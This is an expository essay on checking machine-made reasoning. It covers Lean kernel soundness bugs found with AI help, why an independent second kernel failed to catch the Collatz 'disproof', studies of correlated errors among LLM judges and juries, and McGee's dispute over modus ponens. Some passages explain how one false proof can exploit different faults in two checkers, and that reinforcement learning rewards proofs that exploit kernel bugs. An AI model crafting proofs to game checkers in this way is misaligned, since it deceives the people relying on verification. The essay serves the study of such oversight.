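AI models are also good at finding faults in kernels. Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the official kernel in July 2026, both found with the help of AI. They fixed others in the next version of Lean.

| Date | What happened | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean's official kernel |
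| July 25 | Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture | Lean's official kernel and, separately, nanoda |
| August 10 | A new version of Lean included 12 fixes and improvements to the kernel | Lean's official kernel |
| September 9 | Trail of Bits published a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean, outside the kernel |

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July faults with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious program could have used the fault to get any statement accepted. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), this is somewhat less serious because a malicious program running alongside the kernel already had cruder ways to cheat. Users who have reason to suspect a proof are supposed to check it with Comparator, which keeps the suspicious file away from the final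 check. This fault did not affect Comparator.

The Collatz case was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar, who had earlier helped to build Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the proof.

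*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain complicated kind of definition, so a violation of the rules there could go unnoticed. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura stresses that this was a mistake in the program and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", meaning that the kernel wasn't following the written rules, which were fine.

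The notes for the August version (Lean, 2026) list twelve changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. According to the notes, five of the twelve repair soundness faults and a sixth repairs a possible one. Two of the five faults, including the one behind the Collatz "disproof", could also let a false proof past Comparator unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda as well.

The September fault was different because it was in a basic function for cutting up text and was not a soundness bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual tick beside an obviously absurd proof. The security firm found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. A perfect kernel would not have prevented it, because users also rely on the software that runs the kernel and displays its result.

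Bugs like these also occur outside Lean and without AI. Harrison mentioned in 2006 that somebody had announced a computer solution to an open problem, only to trace it to a bug in the prover. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the Collatz affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that he was not gloating, because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and another could turn up any day. His title refers to a difference in design between HOL Light and Lean. HOL Light builds complicated definitions out of its few basic rules, outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't make it accept a falsehood. Lean's kernel handles such definitions itself, and the Collatz bug was in that code.

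More effort now goes into finding such bugs. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards any proof that passes the check, including one that exploits a bug in the kernel. De Moura (2026) warned in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* in May, before either of the July bugs came to light, that such systems would exploit every shortcut. None of the Lean faults described here involved modus ponens.

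### Why the second checker did not help

A proof accepted by two independently written kernels is very likely to be correct if the kernels' faults are unrelated and any flaw in the proof would be accidental. For example, if each kernel wrongly accepts one in a million proofs with accidental flaws, only about one in a million million such proofs will get past both.

But that calculation applies to accidental errors. A person or a model with access to both kernels can keep altering a false proof until both accept it, and then submit only that version. The kernels' faults don't have to be related, as long as one proof can exploit both.

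The Collatz "disproof" exploited a different fault in each of two checkers. The official kernel skipped part of a definition, so the proof could contain anything there, including something designed to exploit nanoda's fault. Only nanoda checked that part, and it failed to check a certain name. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the official kernel's fault made this sort of combination possible.

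A week before the report about Lean, Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in nanoda and its developer had fixed it. According to skybrian's extracts, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both faults were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

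Lean4lean would not have helped either, because Carneiro had copied its handling of these definitions from the official kernel, including the fault. Its different programming language and author gave it some independence from the official kernel, but not in the code that handled these definitions. A user who counted the three kernels as three independent checks would have overestimated the protection they gave.

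De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both programs up to date, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This is fair, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the "disproof", and each additional kernel makes a joint exploit harder to find. But how much a second kernel adds depends on whether somebody could build one false proof that both accept, which is harder to determine than whether the two have had the same bugs so far.

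### What the kernel does not check

Even a flawless kernel shows only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone has to translate the original claim into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is accurate.

A formal statement can fail to express the intended claim, as a simple example with subtraction shows. On the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean's subtraction never goes below 0, so 2 − 9 is 0. Suppose someone tries to state that every number n from 2 upwards is prime by writing "for every n from 2 upwards, there is a prime p such that p − n = 0". The intended claim is false, because 9 isn't prime. The formal statement is true and easy to prove by taking p = 2, since 2 − n is 0 for all these numbers. Every kernel would correctly accept the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), about a large collaborative effort in Lean, calls a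 verified proof of a flawed statement "mathematically meaningless".

To know what a formal proof establishes, people have to read the definitions used in the theorem's statement, but not those used only in its proof. In November 2026, after the release of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a critic objected that the proof used a trivially true condition, and that the kernel had checked only how the proof was put together, not whether the argument held. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof these are the same thing. The final theorem has no conditions attached, so if a sound kernel accepts it, it follows from the axioms, however odd the definitions used in the proof may look.

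The reply separates three questions that are easy to run together:

- Does the statement follow from the axioms?
- Did the checking program work properly, with nobody adding an axiom or bypassing the kernel?
- Does the formal statement express the claim that people had in mind?

An odd definition in the middle of a proof bears on none of these questions, but one in the *statement* bears on the third. Independent kernels are meant to settle the second question and can't help with the third, however many are run. People had run some on this proof too.

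Comparator leaves the third question to people. A person writes the statement with a gap where the proof should be, the AI fills the gap, and Comparator checks that the AI has proved that exact statement. The person can then concentrate on the few lines of the statement and the definitions they depend on, even if the proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. If the AI also writes the statement and a second model checks the translation, the user relies on one language model to catch another's translation errors.

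## What experiments show about models judging models

A model judge can catch another model's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers measure how often judges make the same mistakes by using questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, multiple-choice exams and programming tasks that come with tests.

### Judges that vote for their own answers

When a language model has to choose between its own answer and another model's, it often chooses its own. This may be fair, because a strong model's answers usually are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the justified choices from the unjustified ones. They had eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, exam questions and short programming exercises.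 Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without being told which model had written which answer. The researchers tested the judges on the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

Much of the self-preference was deserved. When the largest Qwen model voted for its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still voted for its own 86% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. When these stronger models did answer wrongly, though, they tended to vote for their own answer more often than weaker models did.

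This may be favouritism, but a judge that couldn't solve a problem is probably also bad at recognising the right answer to it, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by keeping the better answer in each pair and replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, authorship didn't affect its earlier choices, so only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

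On the mathematics problems it had got wrong, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own answer a 28% chance of being the better one, on average, and other models' wrong answers about 30%, so it showed no self-preference. The largest Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 54% and other models' about 34%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points, though based on only 20 problems. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies using the score for other models' wrong answers as a baseline. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the reported self-preference exceeded that baseline. The excess was clearest in larger models and on exam questions, where seven of eleven judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

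Since favouritism isn't the main problem, never letting a model grade its own work won't be enough. A judge that votes for anybody's wrong answer to a problem it can't solve will grade other models' answers no better than its own. Having the judge reason at length before it votes may help. Chen and colleagues found that this made judges less likely to vote for their own wrong answers, while Roytburg and colleagues found that, measured against their baseline, it helped some models and made some of the Qwen models worse.

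### Different models, same wrong answers

A judge from another company would be a good safeguard if it failed on different questions from the model it judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

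When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

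They also looked at using one of these models to mark the others by comparing their answers with its own. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. As a result, judges gave weaker models better marks than they deserved and stronger models worse ones. A judge that ranks models this way can't discover that one of them is better than itself.

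Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency when judges read free-form answers and decided for themselves which were right. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

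To measure how alike two models are, it isn't enough to count how often they agree, since two good models will often agree just because both are right. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and they err independently. They will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions. The simplest correction compares the agreement beyond this with the most there could have been:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

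If the two models matched on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. The measure that Goel and colleagues use also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. Across nine judges and 39 graded models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

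They also compared 130 models and found, like Kim and colleagues, that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They used only pairs from different developers, because one model may have been trained on another's output. If a developer trains a model on text written by the judge, the judge may also grade that model too highly, a problem known as preference leakage. Users may have no way of knowing that a model was trained this way, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

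Misleading questions explain only part of why models share wrong answers. Such a question could lead two models to the same wrong answer, and people might well choose it too. But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

### How much a different family of models helps

Using judges from different families should make their errors less alike, and it does. But the benefit to the user is small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that *both* accept is then

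p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the rate at which two independent models would both accept a false claim, and the second is the increase due to their tendency to fail on the same claims. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but making each model slightly more accurate, so that it accepts 15% of false claims, reduces it to 6.8%.

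The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. They recorded the models' answers and trained *probes*, small programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they belong to the same family.

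The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, so two probes together accepted fewer false claims, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Even after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both answers in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for both probes.

A more accurate judge is therefore usually a better check, although its remaining errors may be more like those of the model it grades. In the formula, making fewer errors can outweigh sharing a larger proportion of them with that model.

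### Juries

Many evaluation systems take the majority verdict of several models. If the verdicts were independent and each model was right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a jury of nine models from seven families on questions about inference. For most questions, each model read two statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For the rest, it chose the better explanation of two observations. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

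On the main set of questions, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), converts k judges with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent votes. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators, who were less alike, was 5.8.

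All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If they had been independent, this would be expected less than once. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, far below the 99.99% that nine independent votes would have justified. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating which judges to trust, made up at most 11% of it.

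| Questions | Majority of the jury | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Does one statement follow from another? (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is better? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The last row is from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which 15 models voted on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes didn't identify the right answer. A jury of models is still a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad one when a user doesn't know beforehand which is best, but it provides less assurance than its size suggests.

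Asking the same model several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of two responses in examples designed to fool judges. The smallest Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five. The Qwen models' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94 between attempts, so nearly all of them were systematic faults rather than random slips. Mixed juries also did worse than independent judges would have.

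Some of a judge's faults show up only when the user changes the question. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges in the study, reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, which asking again in the same order wouldn't have revealed. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate. The weakest judge's verdicts improved by around 30 percentage points when it debated a much stronger one, but the researchers don't attribute the improvement to the debate because the software hadn't recorded which replies it failed to read.

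Agreement is an especially unreliable sign of truth when a model is very consistent. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course put difficult questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On 77% of the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and on those questions that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of this consistency had little to do with science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions the size of the drop is uncertain.

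A small follow-up compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer to ten of them. Between four and five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter when wrong. For the largest Claude model, the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found an even closer match in confident mistakes. It compared language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster kind of model, at grading answers against a list of criteria. All three language models in a jury gave verdicts on 83 of Jev's confident errors, and the jury's middle verdict repeated the error in 82 of them. Asking this jury for a second opinion would therefore have corrected only one of the 83 errors.

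### Do judges check the reasoning?

A judge can mark a solution by checking whether each step is justified, or by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. The studies described so far can't distinguish these methods, because a judge that is good at solving the problems will usually do well in these studies even if it only compares answers.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) wrote solutions to ordinary mathematics problems that had correct answers but flawed reasoning. For each one, they either shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted a piece of information from the problem so that the solution used a number the problem no longer gave. Nine reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) and 195 people then graded the solutions. The instructions explained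 that such reasoning was flawed and included six graded examples.

| Task | Nine reasoning models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade good reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grade bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grade bad reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best on the last task, and OpenAI's o1, a much older model, did worst. The models could solve nearly all the problems, so the difficulty of the mathematics doesn't explain their failures.

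In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the problem is to find the number of trucks. The bad solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the answer must be 20 without deriving it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It credited the student with explaining that the trucks plus twice the trucks make 60, a step that a good solution would include but this one omitted.

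The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because people graded only the easier problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. People were also hardly better than chance at noticing a missing step. Whether an omitted step makes a solution wrong is partly a matter of convention, although the instructions settled it for this experiment. But the models did so much worse on the last task than on the others that these points can't explain the whole difference.

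Sun and colleagues also have direct evidence that correct final answers misled the judges. They took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had passed and added one to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then reversed their verdicts in 50% to 87% of cases. The judges' written reasoning often showed them solving the problem first and then confirming the answer, but this evidence is weaker because another model classified the reasoning and agreed with human readers only 74% of the time. Models trained specifically to grade individual steps failed in similar ways.

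If a judge works mainly by comparing answers, it will largely make the same errors when judging as when solving. This would help explain why good solvers make good judges in Chen and colleagues' study, and why judges are so unreliable on problems they can't solve. Approval from such a judge would also be poor evidence about any particular step. Mahran's imaginary judge ignored the reasoning because its instructions mentioned only the final answer, but the judges in these experiments often relied on the answer even when instructed to grade the reasoning.

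### How much human work a judge can save

Even an error-prone judge can be useful if people measure its errors and correct for them. Suppose a company wants to know how often a new model is right. People check a random sample of its answers, and the judge grades that sample and a very large number of other answers. The sample shows how much too high or too low the judge's grades are on average, and the company corrects its estimate by that amount. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, and it may need fewer human labels for the same precision.

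Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

An example with simple right-or-wrong grading shows where the half comes from. If the judge's grades are free and unlimited, the best correction saves a share of the labels equal to r², where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. Suppose the new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 100 answers, the same number the model gets wrong. The saving then depends on which 100 answers the judge misgrades.

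| The judge's mistakes | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers and passes no wrong ones | 44% |
| It rejects 50 right answers and passes 50 wrong ones | 20% |
| It passes all 100 wrong answers | 0% |

The first row is the best case for such a judge. In general, if the model is right with probability p, the most the judge can save is 1 − 1/(2p), which approaches but never reaches a half as p approaches 1. The last row is the worst case. The judge shares all the model's errors, so it passes every answer and its grades contain no information. A judge whose only errors were marking 20 right answers wrong could save 81%.

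In this example, the judge's accuracy means how often it grades correctly. For yes-or-no questions, a judge that compares answers with its own grades correctly exactly when its own answer is right, so this is the same as being good at the questions. With more possible answers the two can differ, because a judge that is wrong itself may still rightly reject a different wrong answer. The example also assumes that the judge is at least somewhat likelier to pass right answers than wrong ones. (A judge that was reliably wrong would be very useful, since people could reverse its verdicts.)

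The limit applies to estimating an overall score. A weaker judge can still point out a particular mistake that a person can then confirm. But the limit does apply to testing a new model that may be better than any existing one, which is where companies would most like to use judges. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings.

### Where there is no answer key

Users mostly want judges for questions whose answers nobody has checked, where they can't count shared errors as these studies do. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model separately about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error.

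This gives a minimum, which may be well below the true figure. In an illustration by Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100. The test detects the 6 pairs in which they also accept the true claim. In the other 4, they accept only the false claim, and without knowing which claim is true, nobody can distinguish this from both models being right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the verdicts can raise the minimum without some assumption about which claims are true. Across three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but the test could certify only 2% to 11% as false. The test works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the models people would be most inclined to trust.

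An answer key can contain mistakes too. Ding found a science question whose listed answer was B although all four models answered D, and suspects that a few of the listed answers are wrong. When the key is wrong and the models agree on the right answer, the study counts their agreement as a shared error. In Kohli's study, the key is the majority opinion of the annotators, so a judge that disagrees with most of them is always counted as wrong.

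These studies also don't usually show why two models make the same mistake. Models that choose the same wrong answer about Colombian law may have reasoned badly in the same way, or they may have reasoned well from the same false belief about the law. Giving them the correct statute would fix only the second problem.

An answer key also could not reveal a fault in the ordinary rules its writers used, which included arithmetic and modus ponens. If one of those rules were invalid and the models followed it too, their answers would match the key and the study would record no error. The test with opposite claims has a similar limit, since it assumes that exactly one claim in each pair is true.

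## When the rule itself is in dispute

An answer key can't settle a dispute about a rule of inference, because whoever writes the key has to take a side. Even modus ponens has been in dispute since 1985, when the logician Vann McGee argued that it can lead people from beliefs they should hold to a belief they shouldn't.

### McGee's election

Before the US presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. A second Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, observes that people who had seen the polls had good reason to believe the first two of these sentences, but not the third:

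1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

The inference from sentences 1 and 2 to sentence 3 is an instance of modus ponens. It is unusual only in that its "Q" is itself an "if" sentence.

To use invented numbers, suppose the polls gave Reagan a 70% chance, Carter 25% and Anderson 5%. Sentence 1 is certain, because there were only two Republicans in the race, and sentence 2 is 75% likely. If the inference is valid, sentence 3 must be true whenever sentence 2 is, so it should be at least 75% likely. But if Reagan loses, Anderson's chance of winning is only 5 in 30, or about 17%.

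In another of McGee's examples, he sees a large creature struggling in a distant fishing net and thinks it is a fish. He also believes that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it's a lungfish. But he doesn't conclude that if it has lungs, it's a lungfish, because lungfish are rare and a creature with lungs is more likely to be a porpoise.

McGee suspects that logicians generalised too quickly. They had looked at many "if" sentences, but hardly any that contained another "if". He sees no reason to doubt modus ponens for the simple sentences, those without a second "if". He adds that even if people can see that each instance of a valid rule, taken individually, is correct, they may not be able to see that *every* instance is. Dogramaci raised a similar doubt about the last step of the truth-table argument.

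### Replies to McGee

It is hard to avoid the problem by rejecting sentence 1. Everyone agrees that if a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will. Sentence 1 follows by exportation, the principle that takes "if P and Q, then R" to "if P, then if Q, then R". McGee proves that, under some modest assumptions, the only "if" that obeys both exportation and modus ponens is the one in the truth table. This leaves three main positions:

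| Theory of "if" | Sentence 1 | The step to sentence 3 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | accept | accept | accept |
| Modus ponens without exportation | reject | accept | reject |
| Exportation with restricted modus ponens (McGee) | accept | reject | reject |

By the truth table, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so Reagan's victory made sentence 3 true. Its probability was the chance that either Reagan or Anderson would win, exactly 75%, so the inference did not lower the probability. But hardly anyone uses "if" this way. People who expected Reagan to win did not think that Anderson would win if Reagan lost.

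The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory keeps modus ponens and gives up exportation. It makes an "if" sentence true when the second part is true in the most similar possible world where the first part is true. This makes sentence 1 false, because the most similar world in which a Republican wins is the actual one, where Reagan won, and among the worlds where Reagan loses, the one most like the actual world is one where Carter wins. McGee, who discusses the theory for sentences with "would", objects that people still accept sentences like sentence 1.

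Logicians could also translate sentence 1 into their formal language as "if a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will". The English argument would no longer be an instance of modus ponens, and the formal rule would need no exceptions. McGee finds the choice between this and his own proposal somewhat arbitrary. The choice would make little difference to an evaluator of English arguments, who would still have to stop people from inferring sentence 3.

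Zucchi, in *Language and logic*, puts the case in terms of truth. With hindsight, sentences 1 and 2 were true and sentence 3 was false, because Carter would have won if Reagan hadn't. This is less decisive than it seems, because using "would" in a conditional can change its meaning. If a cake has vanished and only Ann and Ben were in the house, we can be sure that if Ann didn't eat it, Ben did, without believing that if Ann hadn't eaten it, Ben would have.

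Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, defend the rule by explaining away people's reluctance to accept the conclusion. They argue that two features of how people interpret the sentences, both unrelated to validity, distort their judgement. Such a defence must work for McGee's example of the creature in the net as well as for his election example. Philosophers are still publishing replies to McGee's article forty years later.

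### Evaluators that take sides

Suppose a developer gives two reasoners 100 arguments like McGee's. The first reasoner always draws the conclusion and the second never does. An evaluator that accepts modus ponens without exception will give the first reasoner 100% and the second 0%, because it counts each failure to draw the conclusion as a mistake. An evaluator that rejects modus ponens when the conclusion is itself an "if" sentence will reverse the scores. Each evaluator's scores depend on the rule it already accepts, so they aren't evidence about which rule is right.

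The truth-table argument for modus ponens doesn't decide between them. The second evaluator's restricted rule allows the step to line 3, because "Q is true" isn't an "if" sentence, even when Q is one. McGee's supporters reject line 2, a premise, because they don't think the truth table gives the meaning of the English word "if". Their objection therefore has little to do with the argument's circularity.

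McGee also doubts that a proof would change people's minds about the conclusion. He imagines a future linguist who has proved that modus ponens preserves truth in English. On seeing the creature in the net, the linguist could deduce that the sentence "if it has lungs, it's a lungfish" is true. But, like McGee, the linguist still wouldn't believe that if it has lungs, it's a lungfish.

### How language models judge disputed inferences

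In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested 29 models on McGee's pattern, with basketball teams in place of candidates. They asked whether the conclusion had to be likely if the first premise was certain and the second was likely. The models that did best on undisputed inferences all accepted the pattern when they answered immediately. Reasoning step by step helped a lot, but most of the best models still accepted it surprisingly often. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralised from simple cases, as McGee thinks logicians did. The researchers took their standard from experts' reports of human judgements and did not test people themselves.

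They also found contradictions that an evaluator can detect without taking a side. In one example, two arguments share the first premise "Fido the dog is inside, or else he must be in the garden" and the conclusion "Fido is inside." The second premise is "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" in one argument and "Fido might not be in the garden" in the other.

The GPT-4 models accepted the argument with "it's not the case that Fido must be" and rejected the one with "might not". They also accepted that if Fido might not be in the garden, it's not the case that he must be. These three answers can't all be correct, whatever the right logic of "must" is.

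More recent models are often consistent, but their scores still depend on which logic the answer key uses. In traditional (Aristotelian) logic, "all unicorns are hairy" implies "some unicorns are hairy", because the logic assumes that there are unicorns. Modern logic doesn't assume this, so the inference is invalid. In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models 24 forms of argument that are valid in traditional logic, only 15 of which are valid in modern logic. GPT-5 accepted those 15 and rejected the other nine every time, so it scored 100% by the modern key and 62.5% by the traditional one. The smallest Qwen model accepted all 24 in English, which reversed the two scores.

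Training models to reason at length made them more likely to follow modern logic. On English arguments about things that exist, one mid-sized Qwen model scored 70% when graded by modern logic, while its reasoning version scored 98%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview mostly followed modern logic for things that exist and traditional logic for things that don't. This is odd because the traditional assumption is safe only for things that exist.

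Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found a similar preference for textbook logic where it departs from everyday judgement. For instance, the truth table for "if" allows the inference from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this, but the four reasoning models almost always accepted it. The same reading of "if" allows the inference from "Reagan will win" to "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". A jury of such models might well agree unanimously on a disputed inference simply because their training gave them all the same reading.

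Instructions only partly changed which standard the models applied. When Ozeki and colleagues told them to consider plausibility, relevance and common sense, two of OpenAI's open-weight models still followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgement. Telling models to follow formal logic worked much better. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, also reports that models had trouble switching standards. It used sentences like "adults have driving licences", which make it reasonable to expect that a particular adult has one but don't strictly imply it. Models were right 59% to 87% of the time about what it was reasonable to infer, but only 25% to 61% about what didn't strictly follow.

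A model may also accept an inference without following any rule for it. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models about inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". They scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer was yes or on those whose right answer was no, whichever was lower. Most models favoured one answer whatever the question, so only nine beat chance. To find out which rule a model judge uses, a user therefore has to ask both whether a conclusion follows and whether it fails to follow.

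### Choosing a logic as scientists choose a theory

Scientists have no answer key either, and Quine thought people could choose a logic the way scientists choose a theory. Boghossian describes the procedure roughly as follows. Physicists start with a theory and a logic, and use the logic to derive a prediction from the theory. If an experiment contradicts the prediction, they can change the theory, the logic or both. They then compare the possible pairs and keep the one that best combines simplicity with successful prediction.

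In 1969 the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested giving up a rule of classical logic, distributivity, for some cases in quantum mechanics. The rule takes "P, and either Q or R" to "either P and Q, or P and R". Suppose that a particle has an exact momentum, and that it is either in one region or in another. The rule implies that it either has that momentum and is in the first region, or has that momentum and is in the second. But quantum mechanics doesn't allow a particle to have both an exact momentum and so definite a position.

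Boghossian objected to Quine that comparing the pairs already requires core principles of logic, such as modus ponens. Oxton points out that this objection is much weaker once Boghossian himself allows rule-circular arguments, because Quine's followers can then use them too. But even if they may use a rule in the comparison, the comparison might not be able to expose a fault in that rule.

Boghossian and Wright argue that, for some inference rules, a false prediction couldn't give us reason to doubt the rule. Suppose physicists use such a rule to derive a prediction that turns out to be false, and they begin to suspect the rule. They have a problem only if the prediction really follows from their theory. If they need the suspect rule to show that it does, then doubting the rule also removes their reason for thinking there was a problem.

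Joshua Schechter suggested a way round this. If a witness testifies "I am unreliable", we can conclude that he is unreliable without trusting him. He is either unreliable or reliable, and if he is reliable, his testimony is true, so he is unreliable. Perhaps we could use the same kind of argument to show that a rule is unsound. Boghossian and Wright reply that a failed prediction depends on many assumptions besides the rule. If the rule is sound, the failure only shows that one of the other assumptions is false.

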